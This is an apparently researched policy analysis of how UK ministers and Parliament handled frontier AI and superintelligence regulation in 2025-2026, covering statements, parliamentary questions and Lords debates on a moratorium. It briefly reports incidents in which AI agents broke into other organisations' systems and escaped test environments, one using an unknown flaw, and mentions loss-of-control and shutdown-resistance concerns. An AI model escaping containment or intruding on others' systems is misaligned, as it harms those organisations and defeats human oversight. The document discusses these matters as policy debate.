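Pressure for legislation grew in September, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. On 16 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, denying that he had written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation and enclosing an article he had published in the *Times*. He neither committed to a bill nor ruled one out, saying he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

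He gave a fuller answer on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London and a written statement to Parliament. A written statement puts information on the record without a debate or vote in the House. The table sorts the main announcements by whether they concern the law, the government's own institutions, or intentions without a plan.

| Announcement | Kind | Position on 12 October |
|---|---|---|
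| Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI cyber attacks and loss of control | Law | Ministers were considering options and had published no text |
| Access for AISI to new models before release | Institution | In place, with the companies' agreement |
| Use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software | Institution | Two pilots had run, and an extension was starting |
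| A specialist response to serious incidents involving AI agents | Institution | Officials were drawing up plans |
| The AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance | Institution | Already at work |
| Ways to verify developers' claims about their systems | Intention | The government would "explore" how British hardware expertise could help |
| AI as a central focus of the UK's G20 presidency | Intention | For 2027 |
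| "We will legislate wherever necessary" | Intention | No subject, bill or date |

Only the first row concerns law, and it involves amending a bill already in the House of Lords. The statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), gave examples of what ministers might add, such as a way to report near misses and share lessons from AI incidents. Within two weeks the government had tabled a clause on AI agents for that bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the clause as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Although the clause was a real step, it was not the bill Labour had promised.

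The institutional measures are more substantial than the rest of the list. In the two pilots, officials used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. This work is useful, and Narayan had reason to hurry. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported his warning that a major attack on the UK like Australia's recent healthcare breach was "likely, if not inevitable". But the programme protects the government's own systems and places no requirements on the companies that build the models.

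AISI's work comes closer to regulation. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and Narayan told Parliament that they were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that ministers had been negotiating with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. Ministers would not have needed to negotiate if British law gave AISI a right to that access.

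In the speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) explained why he puts institutions ahead of legislation. He recalled that Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills during the Industrial Revolution, but that they "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". In his view, the appointment of four factory inspectors in 1833 made the difference.

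The factory inspectors are a good example, but they support the other side just as well. The Factory Act of 1833 created their jobs, limited children's working hours, and gave the inspectors power to enter mills and enforce the rules. AISI has the expertise that Narayan admires in those inspectors, but no comparable law to enforce.

The speech also shows how far ministers' language had moved since the manifesto. Narayan said that the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and that machines must leave human beings in charge. The government's King's Speech five months earlier had not mentioned AI. In the written statement, Narayan added that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. This is the usual argument for binding regulation, but he announced no frontier AI bill in either the speech or the statement.

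### The position in early December

The documents published since then contain no such bill either. Human control of AI, which Burnham called for on 30 November, is one of four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement. The others are openness about the risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. He hopes countries will sign up to them in a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency. At home, the Prime Minister's Office listed more money for testing and cyber defence. It also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, along with an amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. Khan said the next day that "principles are not laws" and that Labour was still refusing to commit to new laws.

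Reynolds went further on 6 December and rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Officials may hold unpublished draft clauses, perhaps from the work on testing under Starmer. But Parliament has had no text to examine, and the business secretary's comments suggest it should not expect one soon.

His position also differs from earlier explanations. In 2025 the government said a bill would come later because it would be bigger. By December 2026 a senior minister was arguing that a British law would do harm.

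### The case for waiting, and the reply

The oldest argument for waiting is that the UK already regulates AI through existing bodies. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of the UK's approach, traces this to the "pro-innovation" strategy that the Conservative government had adopted by 2022, under which regulators govern AI at the point of use and the government avoids regulating the technology itself. For example, the medicines regulator can assess an AI system that reads scans because it understands medical devices. This approach works well for specialised AI, but much less well for a general-purpose model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use, or that a company runs only inside its own laboratory. Labour seemed to accept this in 2024, when it said in its manifesto that regulators were "ill-equipped" to deal with new technologies.

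Ministers also worry that a new law could hurt growth by burdening British companies or discouraging foreign ones from investing, and that it could be out of date by the time it took effect. Labour's own plan answered much of the concern about burdening British companies, since it covered only a handful of very large developers. On investment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK will get the economic benefits of AI only if people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. That seems right, although nobody has shown that a frontier AI bill would restore trust quickly enough to matter for growth.

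At Labour's 2026 conference, Narayan said the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

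The legal part of this is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A company may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, it usually faces a civil claim from the owners and is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright also does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. When Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. A superintelligent system trained entirely on licensed books would comply with copyright law, but the licences would not make it safer.

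The point about infrastructure is better, since no company is likely to build the world's most powerful model in Britain in the near future. But the government wants more data centres, and Labour promised in the same manifesto chapter to make them easier to build. If ministers are confident that nobody will build superintelligence in the UK, they would also give up very little by banning it.

The most serious argument for delay is that the UK could lose access to foreign models. Reynolds told the BBC that the difficulty would come if the UK took a legal step and, as a result, "lost access to the frontier models", and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin also cites a *Guardian* report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created. That would be a real loss, because early access gives the government time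 to prepare before a model is released. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Ministers have relied on the same principle. In his October speech, shortly after mentioning the ban on AI-made intimate images, Narayan said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" and to have had the British position "upheld in practice". The European Union has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the large American companies have continued to sell there, though they have sometimes released products later than elsewhere. The EU is a much bigger market than the UK, so the companies might not accept British rules as well, but their decision to stay in the EU makes a complete withdrawal from Britain look unlikely, especially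 over a light duty such as reporting serious incidents. Compulsory testing before release would be riskier, because a company could avoid delaying its launch elsewhere by releasing in Britain last.

Ministers say that voluntary testing protects the public, but they fear that companies or the US government would end it if Parliament made testing compulsory. If so, voluntary testing is least dependable when the UK most needs it, for instance when a company has found something in its model that it would prefer not to show anyone. The committee listed the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models among ten gaps in the UK's protections.

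Burnham wants international rules, so that no country loses access by acting alone. Such rules would be better than a British law if they worked, but other governments would have to agree to them, and the US has the most influence over the companies concerned. A British bill would not have to wait for other governments, and it could start with duties that companies already accept voluntarily, roughly as Kyle proposed in February 2024.

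## Parliamentary questions and ministers' answers

Ministers have also had to defend their position in Parliament, where any member can question them. The questions show pressure on the government, and the answers record what it was prepared to say and when. Ministers said much the same thing about superintelligence from November 2025 until the following summer, when they began to describe the danger in much more serious terms. Their position on a dedicated AI bill barely changed.

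### Written questions

Between October 2025 and September 2026, at least five written questions mentioned superintelligence or superintelligent AI, four in the Lords and one in the Commons.

| Tabled | House | Asked by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | Lords | Baroness Eaton (Conservative) | Whether the government had assessed the risk to national security |
| 29 October 2025 | Lords | Not identified | What powers ministers were considering over systems that threaten national security |
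| 26 November 2025 | Commons | Not identified | How the government was monitoring and regulating developments |
| 3 December 2025 | Lords | Lord Robathan (Conservative) | What assessment the government had made of the risks |
| 11 September 2026 | Lords | Lord Goldsmith (Conservative) | What talks the government was holding on international regulation |

This is a minimum, because it comes from web searches for those terms, not a full count of Parliament's database. The searches would miss members who raised the same worry in other words. In December 2025 an MP asked about autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control", a phrase from the head of MI5. Others asked in January about safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, and in February about how the government defined loss of control. The drop from four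 questions in 2025 to one in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that interest fell, especially as peers raised the subject repeatedly in the chamber in 2026. Still, even several times this number would be a very small share of the tens of thousands of written questions members table each year.

Goldsmith signed the campaign statement ten months before he asked his question. He is the only confirmed signatory among the five members who asked questions, but there may be others, because Parallel Parliament does not name two of the five.

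Ministers used the same stock sentence in all four answers from 2025, saying there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". They usually then described AISI's work.

The technology minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not give a yes or no to Baroness Eaton's yes-or-no question in the reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She said that AISI was building an evidence base on risks such as chemical weapons, fraud and loss of control. She answered the peer who asked about powers by listing existing rules on data protection, competition and equality, and named no new power that ministers were considering. Narayan told the MP that the government would take further steps "where required".

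### Lord Hunt's question, 26 January 2026

Oral questions are harder to deflect, because other members can follow up on the spot. The Lords had three relevant sessions in two weeks.

In the first, on 22 January, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, referred to a government promise to legislate on AGI and superintelligence and asked for a timetable. Lord Leong, answering for the government, did not give one. He also did not challenge her premise, although Labour's manifesto had promised rules for the most powerful models and did not mention superintelligence. An earl then asked what specific mechanisms would keep humans in control of autonomous systems. Leong's reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned the moon landing, Henry Ford and £500 million for British AI but did not name a mechanism. He had earlier told peers that AISI did "all the necessary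 tests to ensure safety before any products are rolled out". That overstated AISI's role, since companies choose whether to give it access and it has no power to stop a release.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked four days later what plans the government had "to regulate the development of superintelligent AI". Baroness Lloyd said people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable. She said AISI would help identify "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", and existing regulators would draw on its findings.

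Hunt replied that the companies developing superintelligence did not know how it would turn out and faced no barriers. He quoted AISI's warning that the worst case could be an irreversible loss of control, and urged ministers to discuss safety controls with other countries. Lloyd agreed that AISI's research was serious and that working with other countries was critical, but she said the UK believed in regulating the vast majority of AI "at the point of use". Her reply did not address development, the stage before use that Hunt had asked about.

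Five other peers joined in, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, quoted the manifesto and pointed out that 18 months later the government had published neither the promised consultation nor a draft bill. Lloyd said that ministers "do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions". She said she would update peers "should and when" the government brought forward a consultation, which left open whether there would be one.

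Baroness Harding, a Conservative, recalled that in 1982 the government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of embryology before much of the science was possible. She asked for a similar commission on superintelligence. Lloyd described AISI's research and did not say whether ministers would consider a commission.

Two of the five had signed the campaign statement. Viscount Camrose asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together, and Lloyd pointed to trade deals and to Britain's coordination of an international network on AI measurement. Lord Browne asked Lloyd to assure the House that existing regulatory structures were adequate. She replied that regulators needed the right skills and capacity and that the government was helping them get these, but she did not say that the structures were adequate.

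Three days later, opening a longer debate on an international moratorium, Hunt thanked ControlAI for "the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This links the campaign to some of the pressure on ministers that week, though it doesn't show that ControlAI wrote his question.

### Baroness Berger's question, 3 February 2026

Baroness Berger, another signatory, asked when the government expected AI to surpass human capabilities and what that would mean for the UK. In his opening reply, Lord Leong said that some experts "believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030" (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026). He added that this would significantly affect the economy and national security.

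Leong was reporting other people's forecasts and did not say whether the government agreed with them, which is what Berger had asked. She thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected "over the course of the next couple of years", which was sooner and more definite than anything he had said. Even so, a minister had cited a date in the House, eight days after Lloyd had told it that experts disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable. A government that takes the 2030 forecast seriously has little time to consult, pass an Act and write the regulations under it.

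Berger then asked when ministers would regulate, and argued for independent testing of models before and after release. Leong said the government would "legislate where necessary", carefully and without stifling innovation. He gave no date and did not say what would make a law necessary.

He also cited a "SPACE framework" for safe AI. Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, later asked in writing where the government had published it, according to his *Artificial Intelligence*.

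Three more requests went without a direct answer:

- Lord Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Leong named several international bodies that the UK works with, and no date.
- Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), asked for an expert commission on progress towards superintelligence. Leong said that AISI had carried out more than 30 tests in two months, against "clear red lines" that included deception and self-replication. He did not explain what would happen to a model that crossed one.
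- Viscount Colville, also a crossbencher, asked whether ministers might copy a Californian rule that makes developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before release. Leong said "we must do more", then talked about investment and skills.

By contrast, the Conservative Lord Ranger said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and asked how small British AI companies could win more government contracts.

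### Questions in the Commons

The most substantial Commons exchange took place on 20 May 2026, a week after a King's Speech that included no AI bill. An MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, given warnings that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological weapons. Narayan cited regulation at the point of use, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and AISI. He added that there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that".

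Anneliese Dodds, who had signed the campaign statement, said that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy". The law he described can punish people after the harm, but Dodds had asked about checks that might prevent it.

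The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, Narayan answered that the government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75% of its AI action plan, but he did not mention a bill. The plan is mainly about growth and adoption.

One vague answer was followed by a change in policy. Narayan told another MP that ministers would keep the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill "under review" in case it needed to change because of AI, and in October the government proposed an AI clause for it. The clause was more likely a response to the break-ins by AI agents over the summer than to the MP's question, because it concerns agents that escape control, while the MP had asked about models that find software weaknesses.

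### A change of tone in September

Ministers were still using their earlier arguments in the last days of Keir Starmer's government. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when a Lords minister was asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to the planned Regulating for Growth Bill, a deregulatory measure.

Andy Burnham then abolished the technology department, which had handled most of these questions, and faced an urgent question about it in the Lords (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). On 7 September Narayan gave Parliament a written statement on the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days.

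In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described things that had already happened, and did not use the word "superintelligence" or discuss whether it was possible. He said that if AI advanced faster than the means to control it, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". The security claim in the ControlAI statement is similar, but uses "would" rather than "could".

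His remedies were much milder than the campaign's. He said good security practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and that ministers would consider stronger cyber security guidance or a code of practice. But he also said the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards that applied to them. If organisations can meet those standards and still be broken into, that strengthens the case for duties on the companies running the agents.

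The clearest departure from the old position came outside Parliament in the middle of the month, when a government spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always ...", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Lord Browne had asked about more or less the same issue in January. The spokesperson added that any new measures would be based on evidence and target identified risks, but did not announce any.

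### Lord Goldsmith's question HL3440

Lord Goldsmith, who signed the letter dated 11 September asking Burnham to support a ban, tabled his question the same day. He asked what discussions ministers were having with other governments about "an international regulatory approach to minimise the dangers of superintelligent artificial intelligence". Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September.

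UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that Wood left out the usual sentence about debate and uncertainty and said that rapidly advancing AI brings "serious risks". Wood also made the familiar points that existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use and that AISI shares information with its counterparts abroad. Wood added that the UK chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating AI.

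None of this is regulation, though measuring a model's abilities with other governments could help them agree on rules later. Goldsmith had asked whether they were discussing rules, and Wood mentioned no such talks. He also didn't mention the G20, although Burnham said that same month that AI would be at the top of its agenda during the UK's presidency. Wood didn't repeat the spokesperson's doubt about the existing framework either, so Parliament got a more reassuring account than the spokesperson had given less than two weeks earlier.

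### The answers by date

The table compares the main replies on three recurring points. A dash means that the minister did not raise the point.

| Date | Who answered | Existing regulation | AISI | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | Baroness Lloyd | – | Builds evidence on risks | – |
| 12 November 2025 | Baroness Lloyd | Several sets of rules already apply | Has improved understanding of the risks | "Further steps where required" |
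| 3 December 2025 | Narayan | – | Builds evidence on risks | "Further steps, where required" |
| 22 January 2026 | Lord Leong | Existing regulators apply common principles | Tests products before release | No timetable |
| 26 January 2026 | Baroness Lloyd | Most AI regulated at the point of use | Informs regulators | No speculation about future sessions |
| 3 February 2026 | Lord Leong | Existing rules ensure safety | More than 30 tests in two months | "Where necessary" |
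| 20 May 2026 | Narayan | Regulation at the point of use | Works with companies before release | "Ongoing conversations" |
| 28 September 2026 | Lord Wood | Most AI regulated at the point of use | Shares information abroad | "Targeted action where required" |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | Cyber bill does not fully address AI | Warned him about loss of control | International principles first |

AISI appears in every row of the table. Ministers often cite it when members ask about regulation, although it is not a regulator. It has also issued some of the strongest warnings. On 30 November Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which AISI said that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though AISI was highly uncertain about this.

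At the Liaison Committee, Liam Byrne questioned Andy Burnham about AI that companies use to build better AI. Burnham said that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also said that people in the leading AI laboratories had told him that intervention was needed. In January a junior minister had questioned whether superintelligence was achievable, so Burnham's remarks were a change in the government's view of the risk.

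Burnham's position on legislation had changed much less. He indicated that countries should agree on common principles before the UK passed a dedicated AI law, and the government has set no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not deal with all the wider problems. Ministers used to imply that existing regulators were enough, but Burnham admitted there was a gap and proposed to fill it through diplomacy first.

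### Why a full answer can commit ministers to nothing

Members usually ask what plans, assessments or discussions the government has. A minister can answer truthfully by describing the current situation, even if the government has no plan. Ministers must not mislead Parliament, but they do not have to invent a policy or reveal one that colleagues have not agreed. Junior ministers, who gave most of these answers, have little freedom to go beyond the agreed position. By convention, ministers also do not disclose the contents of the next King's Speech, which gave Baroness Lloyd a legitimate reason not to discuss a bill.

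The phrase "legislate where necessary" does not commit the government to legislating, because ministers decide what is necessary and have never told Parliament what test they would apply. A minister who said that the government would act once a model failed a particular AISI test would be making a commitment, because members could check whether the government had kept it.

Members have few ways to insist on a better answer. The Speaker does not judge whether a reply has dealt with the question, and a peer who gets an evasive reply can usually only hope that someone else will follow up. Clement-Jones did so on 26 January, asking about the manifesto after Hunt had failed to get a satisfactory answer on regulation. Their questions changed nothing in law, but usefully established that the government had no consultation to show and would not promise one.

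### Petitions

Members of the public can also press for an answer through Parliament's petitions website. The government responds to petitions that get 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider debating those that get 100,000. Reaching either threshold does not oblige ministers to change the law. Woolley's petition, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, called for an international agreement against developing the technology. In June 2026, with about three months left to run, it had 63 signatures.

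## Debates on superintelligence in the Lords and Commons

Members had more room to argue about what should be done when they held three debates over about seven weeks. One was in the Commons in December 2025 and two were in the Lords in January 2026. Both Lords debates were Questions for Short Debate, so a minister had to reply and no vote followed. In the second Lords debate, a peer asked directly about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and the minister did not mention one in reply.

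### Lord Fairfax's debate, 8 January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". He quoted Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had spoken in October 2025 of future AI systems that might evade human control. In the passage that the House of Lords Library reprinted for peers, McCallum said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. Fairfax went further, calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He also praised the film *Ex Machina*, in which a machine will not let people switch it off.

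Fairfax wanted the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international agreement prohibiting it. These requests go well beyond the campaign statement and are close to ControlAI's aims. He thanked the group for helping him prepare his speech.

Twelve peers spoke in under an hour, followed by the minister, Lord Leong (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At least four were on ControlAI's list of signatories by May: Baroness Foster, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Cass and Viscount Camrose. Baroness Ritchie credited the group's briefings. Several speakers used the same material, such as the 2023 warning about extinction, and Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because colleagues had already read them out. The warnings had therefore reached a range of peers, but the speeches were not 12 independent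 assessments of the risk.

Only Goldsmith joined Fairfax in asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until people know how to control it. He said that "many in this Room today" had already called for one. If he meant the signatories of the campaign statement, he overstated what they had signed. He also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

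Most of the others wanted something short of a ban. Cass, Ritchie, Foster and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked for legislation or a regulatory framework, and Baroness Browning asked about the timescale. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, sought more power and autonomy for AISI. Camrose wanted countries to agree on a definition of AGI, because governments, companies and researchers use the term differently. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that the stalled bill had left businesses unsure what to prepare for.

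Leong repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. When Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers of general-purpose AI a "free pass", Leong said the government was still working out what level to regulate at, and mentioned infrastructure, data and models. He added that, in his personal view, it would be "very difficult for us to have one AI regulation Bill to cover everything".

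Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had told a Commons committee something similar on 3 December. According to the House of Lords Library, she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". But Labour's manifesto had promised rules for a handful of companies, which is far from all-encompassing. Ministers themselves broadened the plan in 2025 by adding copyright.

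### Lord Hunt's debate, 29 January 2026

Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". Ten peers spoke before the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra. At least one of the ten, Baroness Foster, was on ControlAI's list by May, and she and Hunt thanked the group for its support. The table uses the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

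| Speaker | View of a moratorium | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt (Labour) | In favour | Talks with other countries, and safeguards built into development |
| Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | In favour | Binding international regulation |
| Bishop of Hereford | In favour | A halt until machines have human virtues and people can shut them down safely |
| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | In favour | Recognition of extinction risk as a national security priority |
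| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | In favour | International "red lines" and rules on development as well as use |
| Baroness Neville-Jones (Conservative) | Desirable, but impossible in the short term | Duties on researchers and companies to report what they are doing |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) | Unenforceable | An ethics commission, and consultation on compulsory testing |
| Lord Patel (crossbench) | Would not work | Measured regulation, in co-operation with other countries |
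| Lord Stevenson (Labour) | Against suppressing superintelligence | A regulatory structure that could cope with it |
| Lord Markham (Conservative) | Against a one-sided moratorium | Heavy investment in testing and kill switches |

Even among peers interested enough to attend, only half thought the government should pursue a moratorium. The objections were mostly practical. Neville-Jones said she entirely agreed with Hunt about the danger, and Patel said recursive superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself, would pose the greatest danger.

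### The extinction warning and the doubts about it

Fairfax told peers that the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, most AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. He argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation.

These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and nobody can check them the way an engineer checks an aircraft's failure rate. Strasburger's comparison still has some force, because no regulator would let an airline fly while experts disagreed about whether the chance of a crash was 1% or 10%.

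The doubters mostly questioned the timing. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party said there was a lot of hype about AGI and that more and more experts thought large language models would never achieve it. She was more worried about relying on AI that needs electricity and data cables, and described a power cut in Berlin that week that had affected 45,000 households.

Tarassenko gave a more careful version on 29 January, using a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, AI about as capable as an unskilled person, to level 5, superintelligence that outperforms all human beings. In his view AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had already reached level 5 at that narrow task, while general AI was still at level 1. He noted that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton thought superintelligence was much closer than fellow researcher Yann LeCun did.

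The Lords Library had told peers that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control. That was harder to claim without qualification by September, when Narayan reported that an AI agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The reported incidents all happened during testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, so they were far from causing human extinction. But they weaken the argument that loss of control is too remote for Parliament to plan for.

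Kidron questioned the premise on different grounds, saying that AI would evade control because people had built systems for which nobody was responsible, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". Her example was the dependence of British defence and public services on American suppliers. A moratorium on superintelligence would do nothing about this dependence, which the government could address without anyone else's agreement.

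### The Warnock inquiry as a model

On 8 January, Baroness Harding proposed a commission on AI modelled on Mary Warnock's embryology inquiry, an idea she raised again with Lloyd on 26 January. Warnock's committee recommended banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, at a time when scientists could keep one alive for only a couple of days, and the rule has lasted 40 years. Harding wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to do the same for AI, because AISI examines capabilities and nobody is asking what models should do.

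Hunt took up the idea on 29 January, saying that Warnock's work on in vitro fertilisation set a standard "long before the scientific developments made it possible". This overstates the history, since the first IVF baby was born in 1978, four years before the inquiry began. The inquiry's 14-day limit did come before the relevant science.

Tarassenko suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, could run such a commission. Clement-Jones said the Lords' own AI committee had recommended Warnock's approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it.

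The model has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it was slow. Warnock reported in 1984, but Parliament did not pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act until 1990. Fairfax feared that there might be only five years in which to act, and Cass thought it could be less. Second, the model relied on a rule that is easy to check by counting 14 days, whereas peers could not yet agree on what counts as AGI. A commission could still help find an equivalent line, such as a particular ability that no company may build into a model, and it would cost very little. Neither Leong nor Lloyd said whether the government would consider a commission.

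### Treaties, rivals and enforcement

Supporters of a moratorium had to explain why rival powers would agree to one. Hunt pointed to the nuclear arms treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has ratified. He argued that no government, including those of the US and China, has an interest in losing control of its own military systems.

Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as a precedent. He wrongly said that every country had signed it within two years; universal ratification took until 2009. The protocol came into force in 1989 with far fewer members, and it worked because they included the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. That makes it a better precedent than he claimed, because an agreement on superintelligence would also depend on only a few countries and companies.

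Markham, who gave the fullest reply, said that nuclear weapons need huge facilities that other countries can observe, yet North Korea still built them. He thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a moratorium might let a rogue state or al-Qaeda win.

Goldsmith had already described the main difficulty with Markham's point on 8 January. The most advanced AI depends on chips made by a small number of specialised machines and installed in massive data centres. A terrorist group is very unlikely to build such a data centre unnoticed. Markham's point would be stronger if the computing power needed fell sharply, or if someone stole a finished model, because a copy is much easier to hide than a data centre.

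He also argued against a "one-sided moratorium", but Hunt had asked about an international one. His objection applies better to Fairfax's request for a ban on British soil, though Britain would lose little from such a ban at present.

Neville-Jones raised the harder objection that, while Donald Trump was president, the US would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others who tried. Foster came closest to answering her. He said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said at Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Hunt had made the same point when he opened the debate. Hassabis's offer is somewhat encouraging, but its condition means he need not do anything until everyone else has agreed. It is useful only if a government is prepared to bring the others together, which Hunt wanted the UK to attempt.

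### The benefits at stake

Patel warned that limits on development could delay new medicines, cleaner energy and better ways to deal with climate change. He gave protein folding as his example. Stevenson argued more broadly that curiosity is part of human nature and the government should not suppress it.

Tarassenko also opposed a moratorium, but his scale partly answers Patel's argument. AlphaFold is a specialised system, so a ban on superintelligence that outperforms people at everything would not affect it. The campaign praises specialised AI for similar reasons in its statement. A ban might still prevent some benefits, since scientists also use general-purpose models, and a law would have to specify how capable such a model could become before it counted as superintelligence.

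### Baroness Lloyd's answer

Lloyd neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium, and her speech did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". She said the government was "prepared to step up to the challenges of AI and take further action", but that she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation ahead of parliamentary announcements". She also said "international collaboration is essential" and listed bodies in which the UK takes part, including the AI testing network that AISI co-ordinates, but none of them was negotiating a moratorium.

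She came closest to an argument at the end, when she described the government's "ambition to be a global leader in the development and deployment of AI" and said, "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took this as a dismissal of the proposal, which is a fair reading of its effect. The blogger lovkush, in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, was struck that she had not directly mentioned superintelligence or catastrophic risk, and said her remarks on AISI's work on human control came closest.

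Lloyd's argument has some merit, because a country with no AI industry would have little influence over how others build AI. But Hunt had said that the danger comes from companies racing because their competitors are racing. Lloyd did not explain how Britain could join the race and also make it safer.

The government was clearer about a domestic ban. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it refused in September to back Alex Sobel's bill but remained open to narrower measures on national security. That refusal did not address the international moratorium that Hunt had asked about.

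### The Commons debates

On 10 December 2025, before either Lords debate, MPs discussed AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they do not hold votes. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate. He thanked two members of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, and urged MPs to read its briefing. ControlAI cannot easily claim credit for the debate, since its May 2026 list includes no MP elected as an independent, but a Labour MP noticed some of its staff in the public gallery.

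Hansard, the official record, lists only those who speak, so the number of speakers is the best available measure of attendance. The table compares the Commons debate, as transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2025), with the two Lords debates.

| | Commons, 10 December | Lords, 8 January | Lords, 29 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who gave speeches, excluding the minister | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Speakers on ControlAI's list by May 2026 | At least 2 | At least 4 | At least 1 |
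| Speakers in favour of a ban or moratorium on superintelligence | 1 | 2 | 5 |

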